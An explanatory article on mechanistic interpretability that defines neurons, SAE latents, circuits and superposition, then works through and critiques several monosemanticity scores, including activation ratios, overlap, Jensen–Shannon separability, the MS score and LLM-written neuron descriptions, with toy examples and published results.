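# Measuring the interpretability of neural networks: single neurons, groups of neurons and circuits

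## What interpretability scores try to measure

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A network computes with many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers design the procedure and choose the data, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network recognises a cat or completes a sentence, and they usually do not know what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover them from the network's internal parts.

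*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network in practical terms, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal such as controlling it. The paper divides this work into decomposition (breaking the network into simpler parts), description (proposing what each part does) and validation (testing the proposal). Interpretability scores are numbers for judging how well the work has gone. Some measure how nearly a single neuron stands for one thing. Others apply to a group of neurons or to a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour.

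### Neurons, directions, latents and circuits

A network processes its input in layers, and a neuron is one unit in a hidden layer. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is clearly above zero.

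In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the neurons sit in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, an MLP layer takes the vector h and adds to it

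W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where σ is the nonlinear function. Each row of W₁ holds the input weights of one neuron, and σ(W₁h + b₁) is the list of all the neurons' activations. The matching column of W₂ is the vector that the neuron contributes to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation.

The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons form a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons that researchers treat as one unit, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. A single neuron is the direction with all the weight on that neuron. Researchers have a reason to study neurons before other directions, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because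 an engineer could rotate its coordinates and undo the rotation in the surrounding weights without changing the network's behavior. Asking whether one coordinate is interpretable therefore makes sense in an MLP layer but little sense in the residual stream.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, in one neuron or across several. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists work in which the word means a neuron, a direction or a node in a circuit. Using the word only for the property makes it possible to ask whether a given neuron matches a given feature.

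A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions automatically. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the SAE takes the activations φ(x) on an input x and computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(φ(x) − b_d) + b_e)ᵢ

and then the reconstruction b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where W, b_d and b_e are weights and biases that the SAE learns. Each dictionary entry is a latent: fᵢ(x) is how strongly latent i is active, and dᵢ is its direction. The dictionary has far more latents than the layer has dimensions, but only a few of them should be active on any one input.

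Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, with neurons or directions as its nodes and the weights between them as its edges. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they describe a car-detecting neuron that responds to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. The wheel and window detectors, the car neuron and the weights that join them make up a small circuit. In transformers, the nodes can also be whole components, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

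### Why researchers want a number

Researchers can study a neuron carefully without a score. Olah and colleagues did this for the curve detectors of InceptionV1, neurons that fire on curved edges at a particular angle. They generated images that made a detector fire as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They inspected the photographs that made it fire, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated photographs until it stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started. They worked out from the incoming weights how the detectors recognize curves, and confirmed that the later neurons that rely on the detectors respond to things with curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, they built a working imitation by setting weights by hand. They still allow that some rare second kind of image might also make the detectors fire.

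Their wider study of individual neurons took thousands of hours. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examined language models, the largest of which have 30 billion parameters and about 2 million neurons, so nobody can study each neuron in the same way.

Scores let researchers compare whole models. Dravid and colleagues searched independently trained models for neurons with closely matching activations. As models grew, these shared neurons became more selective but made up a smaller fraction of the total, a trend that would be hard to establish by looking at neurons one at a time. Scores also let researchers compare kinds of unit. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) rated neurons and SAE latents on fidelity, meaning how well the units reconstruct the original activations, and on stability,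 meaning how far the units remain distinguishable from one another. Neurons had high fidelity, which is almost automatic because a layer's activations are the outputs of its neurons, but their stability was low. Latents were more stable but lost some fidelity.

Interpretability scores can also help researchers choose what to study or how to train a network. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, reported small networks that became more monosemantic with no increase in training loss, a finding that requires some way to measure monosemanticity. When scores are averaged over many units, an SAE can have a respectable average even if its most heavily used latents score poorly. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated, with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation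 on an input, and the latents that contributed most activation were systematically harder to interpret.

Researchers also use scores to check claims of understanding, a step that Sharkey and colleagues call validation. A plausible description of a neuron is easy to write, and a few striking examples will make it look right. A fixed procedure that produces a number lets other people repeat the test and find out if the description fails.

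### Polysemanticity and superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent thing, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

The neuron appears to respond to cats and cars separately, rather than to a property they share, such as sleekness. *What are polysemantic neurons* explains how to test this. A neuron that detected sleekness should also fire on snakes and ferrets, but in experiments of this kind researchers found responses only to cats and cars. Olah and colleagues came to the same view from images they generated to excite the neuron. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element.

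Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately. The problem also seems common. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and only 5,203 neurons had an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. Polysemanticity may not be the only reason, since some neurons may have no meaningful pattern and a better explainer might have succeeded with others. As of 2026, researchers disagree about how readable the neurons of language models are, partly because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are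 as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

The leading explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues found an apparent example in InceptionV1. The layer after the car detector has no clean car neuron, and the car feature is instead spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers interpreted this as a way of saving neurons, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

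A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many almost perpendicular ones. Giving each feature one of these almost perpendicular directions lets a network represent more than n features, but an active feature then also produces a small signal along the other features' directions. When features are rare, two of them are seldom active at once, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove this interference. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks that had to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were often active kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were rare, networks of this type stored more features than they had dimensions. The same network without the ReLU never did so. These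 were toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe, but not the only one. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a layer that multiplies two numbers x and y by approximating (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4. One of its neurons may fire when either number is large, and so look polysemantic, although the layer represents only two quantities. How to fix polysemanticity depends on its cause. A change of axes can give every feature its own unit if there are no more features than neurons and the features lie along separate directions, but not under superposition, where there are more features than axes. A low score for a single neuron does not distinguish between these cases.

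### Five criteria for "monosemantic"

Researchers agree roughly on the idea of a monosemantic unit but test for it in different ways. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies five criteria in current use:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- Its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language.
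- It plays a single causal role in the network's computation.
- No further split into smaller components is possible.

A neuron can respond to coherent inputs without reliably detecting a concept they share. For example, a neuron that fires only on Siamese cats has coherent inputs, but it is a poor cat detector because it misses most cats.

According to the same paper, only two of these criteria define monosemanticity. The unit must map onto one causally relevant variable in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Coherent inputs and reliable detection fit most naturally in the first group, and a short description in the second.

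A unit can pass one criterion and fail another because the criteria concern different things: the inputs that make the unit fire, the words available to describe it, its effects on later layers, and the alternatives to treating it as one unit. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. An observer who knows little thermodynamics would see it respond to warmth and, for no obvious reason, to the mixing of two gases, and would call it polysemantic even though it tracks a single variable. Cases like this count against the belief behind much SAE work that every latent will stand for something a person can interpret in isolation, which *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls the monosemanticity assumption.

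Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can also depend on how finely concepts are divided. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way, and Olah and colleagues traced their input to two separate pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Treating "dog head" as a single concept is enough to explain how the network recognises dogs, but explaining how it handles orientation requires separating the two directions. Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

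The case for the two constitutive criteria is conceptual, and it makes monosemanticity laborious to establish. A researcher has to intervene on the network to show a single causal role, and try some splits to rule out a useful one. Collecting the inputs that make a neuron fire is much easier, but on this view it provides only evidence of monosemanticity.

### A toy layer

A small example shows how scores based on different criteria diverge. Suppose a network receives four equally common kinds of image: a cat, a car, a dog, or an empty scene. One of its layers has three neurons. Neuron A outputs 1 on cats and cars, neuron B outputs 1 on cats and dogs, and neuron C outputs 1 on cats only. Each outputs 0 otherwise. The network's output unit computes ReLU(A + B − 1).

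| Image | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when the image shows a cat, so the network is a cat detector. No later unit takes input from C. The layer has three neurons for three concepts, so superposition does not explain why A and B each respond to two things.

Neuron A is a simplified version of the cat-and-car neuron. Its inputs are not coherent, but the output unit cannot detect cats without it. Neuron C detects cats without error and has a one-word description, but it plays no causal role because the output would be the same whatever value C took.

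## Scoring a neuron from the inputs that activate it

Many monosemanticity scores use only a neuron's activations. They measure whether the inputs that activate a neuron belong together, or whether the neuron reliably detects a concept, but not how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. The procedure is much the same for all of them. A researcher chooses a set of inputs, runs them through the network and records the neuron's activation on each. If the formula depends on the scale of the activations, the researcher rescales them before computing the score. Repeating this for every neuron in a layer gives a list of scores, which researchers usually summarize as an average, a maximum or the share of neurons above a threshold.

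The formulas differ mainly in how much the researcher has to know about the inputs beforehand.

### Known features

In a toy network the researcher makes the data and therefore knows every feature. Jermyn and colleagues generated lists of 512 features, most of them zero in any one example, and squeezed each list into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection. They then trained small networks on tasks such as recovering the original list. To score neuron i, they fed the network 512 special inputs. Input Fⱼ has only feature j active, at strength 1. The score is

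rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)))

where hᵢ(Fⱼ) is the neuron's activation on Fⱼ. This is the neuron's largest response divided by the sum of its positive responses. The constant δ is 10⁻¹⁰ and only prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. Taking max(0, ·) discards the negative activations that some nonlinear functions produce.

In the toy layer of the previous section, neuron A responds equally to cats and cars, so it scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Neuron B, which responds to cats and dogs, also scores 0.5, and neuron C, which responds only to cats, scores 1. In general, a neuron that responds equally to k features scores 1/k.

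Jermyn and colleagues count a neuron as monosemantic if its ratio exceeds 0.999. They call the cutoff arbitrary, but many neurons had ratios very close to 1, so a slightly different cutoff would give similar results. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999.

The ratio treats many weak responses like a few strong ones. A neuron that responds to one feature at strength 1 and to each of the other 511 at strength 0.01 scores 1/6.11, or about 0.16. A neuron that responds only to two features, equally strongly, scores 0.5, although most people would find the first neuron easier to read. The ratio also misses combinations, because the test inputs contain one feature at a time. A neuron that consistently fires only when two particular features occur together responds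 to no single Fⱼ, so it scores 0.

The larger obstacle is that nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network or a way to present them one at a time.

### Labelled inputs

The usual substitute is to compare the inputs that make the neuron fire with the inputs that people have labelled as containing a concept. The simplest comparison is intersection over union, which is the number of inputs that both contain the concept and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one. Neuron A fires on cats and cars, so its score for "cat" is 0.5, and neuron C's is 1. Bau and colleagues made this kind of score well known in *Network Dissection* (2017), where they compared the image regions in which a unit was strongly active with the regions that people had labelled with a concept.

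Overlap measures how reliably a neuron detects a concept, so it falls when the neuron misses examples as well as when it fires on the wrong ones. If one cat in ten is Siamese, the Siamese-only neuron from the previous section has an overlap of 0.1 with "cat". The researcher must also choose an activation level that counts as firing, and the score doesn't reflect how far above or below that level the neuron's activation is.

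Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, first measured overlap across a whole layer. For each concept in a labelled text dataset, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of units on every list by the number on at least one. With four parts of speech as the concepts, the overlap was about 38% for the language model Gemma-2-2B and about 18% for an SAE with 16,000 latents. With the 14 topic classes of the DBpedia dataset, it was only about 9% for Gemma. Gemma's two percentages are hard to compare because adding a concept can shrink the set of units that all the lists share but cannot enlarge it.

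Fereidouni and colleagues object to overlap statistics for another reason. A unit may fire for several concepts but at clearly different strengths, and in their view such a unit can still count as monosemantic. Their separability score therefore compares whole distributions of activations. Let fᵢ be the distribution of a unit's activations on inputs with concept i, for k concepts, and let M be the average of these distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

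JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence equals the average number of bits that a single activation reveals about which concept the input has, if all k concepts are equally common. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and log₂ k when they do not overlap at all. The separability score is √(JSD / log₂ k), which runs from 0 to 1, and a layer's score is the average over its units.

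The toy layer has four kinds of image, so log₂ k = 2. Neuron A outputs 1 on half of the images and 0 on the other half, so H(M) is one bit. Its output never varies within a kind, so every H(fᵢ) is zero and the score is √(1/2) = 0.71. Neuron C outputs 1 on only a quarter of the images, which makes H(M) 0.81 bits and the score 0.64. The formula therefore ranks the cat detector below the neuron that mixes cats with cars. This is reasonable for a measure of information, because learning which half of the set an image belongs to narrows down its kind more, on average, than learning whether it is a cat.

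Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this result by adding a rule that a unit scores 1 if only one concept activates it, so neuron C scores 1. But if C also fired on a single dog in a large dataset, the rule would no longer apply and its score would suddenly drop back to about 0.64. The rule also favours units that rarely fire, since a latent active on only one document in the whole dataset would score 1.

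The scores for Gemma-2-2B show how far the results depend on sparsity and on the choice of dataset:

| Units scored | Active per input | AG News | DBpedia | Emotions | Named entities | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | all | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 285 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 116 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
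| SAE, 65,000 latents | 197 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 93 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Every SAE scores higher than the original model on every dataset, and of two SAEs with the same number of latents, the sparser one always scores higher. Some of that increase may come from the one-concept rule, and some may come from small samples, because the estimated distributions can look separate by chance when a latent fires only a handful of times per concept. The same latents also score very differently depending on the labels. The sparsest SAE scores 0.71 on the four news categories of AG News but 0.45 on six emotions.

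The original units in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream after the MLP layer has added its output, not MLP neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its individual coordinates to separate concepts. The table is good evidence that SAE latents separate these concepts better than arbitrary coordinates do, but it includes no scores for MLP neurons.

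The separability score has some practical value. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one concept at a time from a model's representation while leaving the others intact. Across models, SAEs and datasets, higher average separability was associated with more selective erasure, with a correlation of 0.77 for methods that only partially suppress activations. This correlation is between whole layers and includes the large gap between SAEs and original models, so it does not show that the score can be used to choose the best individual units.

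### Unlabelled inputs

A score that relies on labels covers only the concepts that someone thought to label. Without labels, a researcher can write a description of the neuron and test it, or measure how similar the activating inputs are to one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, measures this similarity for image models with the MonoSemanticity score (MS).

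MS relies on a separate, pretrained image network, the encoder, which turns each image into a vector called an embedding. Similar images should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The researcher then rescales the neuron's activations so that the lowest in the image set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Writing ãₙ for the rescaled activation on image n, the score is

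MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

with both sums over all pairs of different images. It is a weighted average of similarity in which a pair counts heavily only if both of its images activate the neuron strongly. The weights remove the need to decide how many top images to look at, which suits neurons that differ in how often they fire.

Suppose four images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The first two are very similar, and the third resembles neither. The fourth has an activation of 0, so any pair that includes it has no weight.

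| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.772 |

MS is 0.772/1.16, or 0.67. The two similar images dominate because the neuron responds strongly to both.

An earlier preprint of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), has a different formula that divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With six pairs, the example would score 0.772/6, or 0.13. Adding 96 more images that do not activate the neuron would lower this to 0.0002, while the published formula would still give 0.67.

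The reported results can only have come from the published formula. Both versions of the paper contain the same table of best scores, in which some SAE latents reach 1.00. The largest SAEs have 65,536 latents, about 23 of which are active on any one image, so an average latent fires on about 17 of the 50,000 test images. Dividing by the number of image pairs, 1.25 billion, would give such a latent a score close to zero, however similar its 17 images were. Implementations of MS should therefore divide by the total weight.

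There is no need to go through the pairs one by one. If eₙ is the embedding of image n, scaled to length 1, the published formula is equal to

MS = (|Σ ãₙeₙ|² − Σ ãₙ²) / ((Σ ãₙ)² − Σ ãₙ²)

with each sum now over single images. The subtracted terms remove the pairs that match an image with itself.

### Do people agree with MS?

Pach and colleagues tested MS on 1,000 pairs of units from the image model CLIP and from SAEs trained on CLIP and on a similar model, SigLIP. For each pair, participants saw two grids, one per unit, showing the 16 images that most activated that unit. They chose the grid whose images looked more alike and more clearly centred on one thing. In total, 71 people took part, with three judging each pair, and the majority answer counted.

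The majority chose the unit with the higher MS in 82.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The preprint's main text gives lower figures (79.0% overall, ranging from 55.7% to 93.5%), but the table in its appendix matches the published range.

The overall figure gives equal weight to small and large differences in score, but large differences are rare in practice. In one SAE from the study, scores had a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.17, which implies that two randomly chosen latents differ by less than 0.2 on average. For differences that small, people agreed with MS only 56% to 66% of the time. MS can therefore separate clear latents from muddled ones, but it is a weak guide to which of two ordinary latents is more coherent.

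The study also tests a narrow claim, because participants judged whether images looked alike, which is what MS calculates, and saw only the 16 strongest examples. If a unit's 16 strongest images all showed koalas but its weaker ones were unrelated, the unit would look perfect to participants. Its MS would be lower, because the score also includes the weaker images. Pach and colleagues have released the participants' answers and the activations so that other researchers can test new scores on the same pairs.

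### How much of MS is sparsity?

In every CLIP layer that Pach and colleagues examined, the best original unit scores 0.01. The best SAE latent scores between 0.57 and 0.86 in SAEs that have no more latents than the layer has dimensions, and 1.00 in SAEs that have 64 times as many. The original units' low scores may not measure how polysemantic they are, because a unit that is active on nearly every image will score close to 0.01 almost regardless of what it represents.

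A unit could detect koalas perfectly, with a rescaled activation of 1 on the 50 koala photographs among the 50,000 test images and 0.5 on practically everything else. Pairs of koala photographs would then make up about 0.0004% of the total weight, so MS would be almost exactly the average similarity of all the images in the set. Subtracting 0.5 from every activation would leave the information in them unchanged, but MS would become the average similarity of two koala photographs.

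The rescaling step makes this problem more likely. Subtracting the minimum changes MS, while dividing by the range does not, because that factor cancels. Most SAE latents have a minimum of zero, so images that don't activate them get no weight. The original units in this study are mostly coordinates of CLIP's residual stream, which take positive and negative values. After subtraction, an image on which such a coordinate is near zero ends up in the middle of the scale and counts in every pair.

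The averages in the preprint fit this explanation closely. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the original units average 0.0135 in all five layers, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. With a version of CLIP as the encoder, the average rises to about 0.48, and the units of SigLIP also average about 0.48. The score depends heavily on the encoder and barely changes with the model. For these units, it evidently reflects the similarity the encoder assigns to two ordinary images, and provides little information about what any unit responds to.

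Sparser SAEs also had higher MS. When Pach and colleagues allowed about 50 active latents per image, the average MS was 0.07. It rose to 0.16 with 20, 0.19 with 10 and 0.37 with only one. However, the SAE with one active latent captured only 31% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 75% for the SAE with 50.

But sparsity is not enough to produce a high score. If a latent fired on a random handful of images, its expected MS would still be the average similarity of the whole set. Sparsity allows a score to move away from that average, in either direction, and the images decide which way it goes. The results for two CLIP layers show both effects:

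| Layer and units | Active per image | Mean MS | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, original | all | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Layer 11, SAE with 1,024 latents | 20 | 0.03 | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| Layer 11, SAE with 65,536 latents | 23 | 0.03 | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| Layer 22, original | all | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Layer 22, SAE with 1,024 latents | 20 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Layer 22, SAE with 65,536 latents | 23 | 0.17 | 1.00 | −0.11 |

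SAEs of equal size and sparsity have a much higher mean MS in layer 22 than in layer 11, so MS depends on more than sparsity. The later layer probably has more latents that stand for whole objects, which the encoder can recognise as similar.

The best scores are less informative. In layer 11, the larger SAE has a best score of 1.00, but its mean is the same as the smaller one's and its worst score is lower. The larger SAE has 64 times as many latents, which makes extreme scores more likely, and each latent fires on fewer images. If a latent fires on only two images, its MS is the similarity between them, so two nearly identical photographs are enough for a perfect score. A report that gives MS for a set of units should therefore include the distribution of scores and the number of images on which each unit fires, as well as the maximum.

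A high average can also hide repetition, because MS is computed separately for each latent. A dictionary with a thousand copies of a high-scoring koala latent would have a high average. Pach and colleagues compared the top 16 images of every pair of latents in an SAE with 12,288 latents. Only 20 of about 75 million pairs had an overlap above one half, so duplicates do not explain their results.

### Comparing the scores

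The table below compares the scores on the toy layer, with an added neuron G that outputs 1 on cats, 2/3 on cars, 1/3 on dogs and 0 on empty scenes. MS is calculated assuming many images and an encoder that gives two images of the same kind a similarity of 1 and any other two a similarity of 0.

| Score | A (cats and cars) | C (cats only) | G (graded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest response / sum of responses | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
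| Overlap with "cat" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Jensen–Shannon separability | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| MS | 0.50 | 1 | 0.39 |

The scores differ most for G. It responds to three unrelated things, so its MS and its overlap with "cat" are low, but its separability is perfect because its output identifies the kind of image exactly. A neuron like G might be useful to someone who wants to read information out of a layer, but not to someone looking for units that each stand for one thing. Separability is better understood as a measure of how much a unit reveals about a set of labels than of monosemanticity.

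All four scores are highest for C, even though the network doesn't use it, and lower for A, which the network depends on. No score in this family can detect this, because none measures how the network then uses the activation.

Every number in the table also depends on which images the researcher collected. If the set had no images of cars, neuron A would fire only on cats and would score 1 on all four measures. A second meaning that is rare or absent in the data does not lower a score.

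The scores depend just as much on how the labels divide inputs into concepts. Suppose the labels split cats into two equally common kinds, Siamese and tabby. Neuron C has not changed, but its ratio of largest to summed responses falls from 1 to 0.5, and so does its overlap with the best-matching label. Its separability falls from 1 to 0.65, since two concepts now activate it and the one-concept rule no longer applies. Merging labels has the opposite effect. Neuron A, for example, would overlap perfectly with a category that contained both cats and cars. Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a stated set of concepts, which is sensible because a score is hard to interpret without its list of concepts.

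MS needs no labels, but the encoder determines how fine-grained the concepts are. Two animals count as the same thing to the extent that the encoder places them close together. The choice of encoder affects how high the scores are more than how they rank. MS based on CLIP embeddings agreed with the participants in the user study about as often as MS based on DINOv2. But the same SAE latents average around 0.6 with CLIP and 0.2 with DINOv2, so scores from different encoders should never appear on the same scale.

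MS also tends to be lower for broad concepts. Pach and colleagues showed this with photographs from iNaturalist, where every image has a place in the tree of species. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct the activations from a small first group of latents alone, then from a larger group that includes the first, and so on. Early latents tend to capture more general properties than later ones. For each latent, they measured how far down the tree pairs of its top 16 images still shared a branch. Latents in the last group had the most closely related images, and their average MS was 0.24, compared with 0.06 for the three latents in the first group.

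A low MS can mean that a unit responds to several unrelated things or to one very general thing. A latent that fired on every plant and on nothing else would ordinarily count as representing one thing, but it would receive a low MS because photographs of a moss, a cactus and an oak look very different. A researcher has to look at the images to find out which explanation is right.

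## Scoring a neuron by testing a written description of it

A similarity score such as MS leaves a researcher to look at the inputs and decide what they have in common. Another family of scores gives this step to a language model and then tests its answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of texts through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show them to a language model, the describer, which writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
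3. Give the description to a second model, the judge, together with texts that the describer did not see. The judge predicts how the neuron responds to them.
4. Compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The score is the degree of agreement.

Strictly, the procedure scores the description rather than the neuron. The score can be low because the neuron has no simple pattern, because the describer missed the pattern, or because the judge misapplied a good description. Versions of the procedure differ mainly in what the judge has to predict.

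### Predicting every activation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 both to write the description and to test it. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has one activation for each token. The researchers gave GPT-4 five excerpts of 64 tokens, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and it wrote a description. It then used only the description to predict a number from 0 to 10 for every token in new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Correlation ignores overall scale, so predictions that are all half the true value still score 1.

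Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, just over 1,000 had a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that most of these neurons were not very interesting and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. By that standard, even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates.

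In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce made the method efficient enough to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Activations in this model can be strongly negative as well as positive, so the method gives each neuron two descriptions, one for each sign. One neuron's activations are highest on phrases such as "east coast" and lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

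For each neuron, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions from 10 to 20 of the texts that most strongly activated it. A fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on 25 new texts, 20 of them strongly activating and five random. Choi and colleagues kept the description with the highest score. The process cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

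Taking the best of many candidates matters because descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron, a candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A researcher who tested only the first candidate would have concluded that the neuron was uninterpretable.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could check each attempt against the judge and revise it, but made only about three attempts per neuron. The judge had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without fine-tuning, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions are therefore at least as good as careful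 human ones on this test, but their score of 0.61 depends heavily on the judge.

In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) call this kind of score the most widespread automated test. They raise a related objection to it, that a high correlation may reflect the judge's skill at matching patterns instead of the quality of the description.

### Detecting the texts and words that activate a neuron

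Predicting a number for every token is slow. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues (2024) asked the judge the simpler question of whether a text activates the unit. According to Zhang and Wang, this test, called detection, is about 17 times faster, and the cost of processing 1.5 million latents falls from about $200,000 to $1,300.

The result depends on which texts the judge sees. Suppose a neuron activates on 100 texts out of 10,000. Fifty mention Socrates and activate it strongly, while the other fifty mention Los Angeles and activate it more weakly. The 20 strongest texts all mention Socrates, so the describer writes "mentions of Socrates". The judge then labels 40 new texts, half of which activate the neuron. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of activating texts that the judge labels correctly and the percentage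 of non-activating texts that it labels correctly. The table assumes that the judge applies every description without error.

| Description | Activating texts | Non-activating texts | Correct on activating | Correct on non-activating | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates | 20 strongest | 20 random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Socrates | 20 from the whole range | 20 random | 50% | 100% | 75% |
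| Greek philosophers | 20 strongest | 20 random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Greek philosophers | 20 strongest | 20 about Plato | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Socrates or Los Angeles | 20 from the whole range | 20 random | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The description "Socrates" covers only one of the neuron's two meanings, but it gets a perfect score when the test contains only top activations and random text. Sampling activating texts from the whole range of activations reveals the error, because half of those texts mention Los Angeles. The description "Greek philosophers" is too broad, but random texts don't reveal this because they rarely mention any philosopher. Its score drops only when the test includes near misses, such as texts about Plato.

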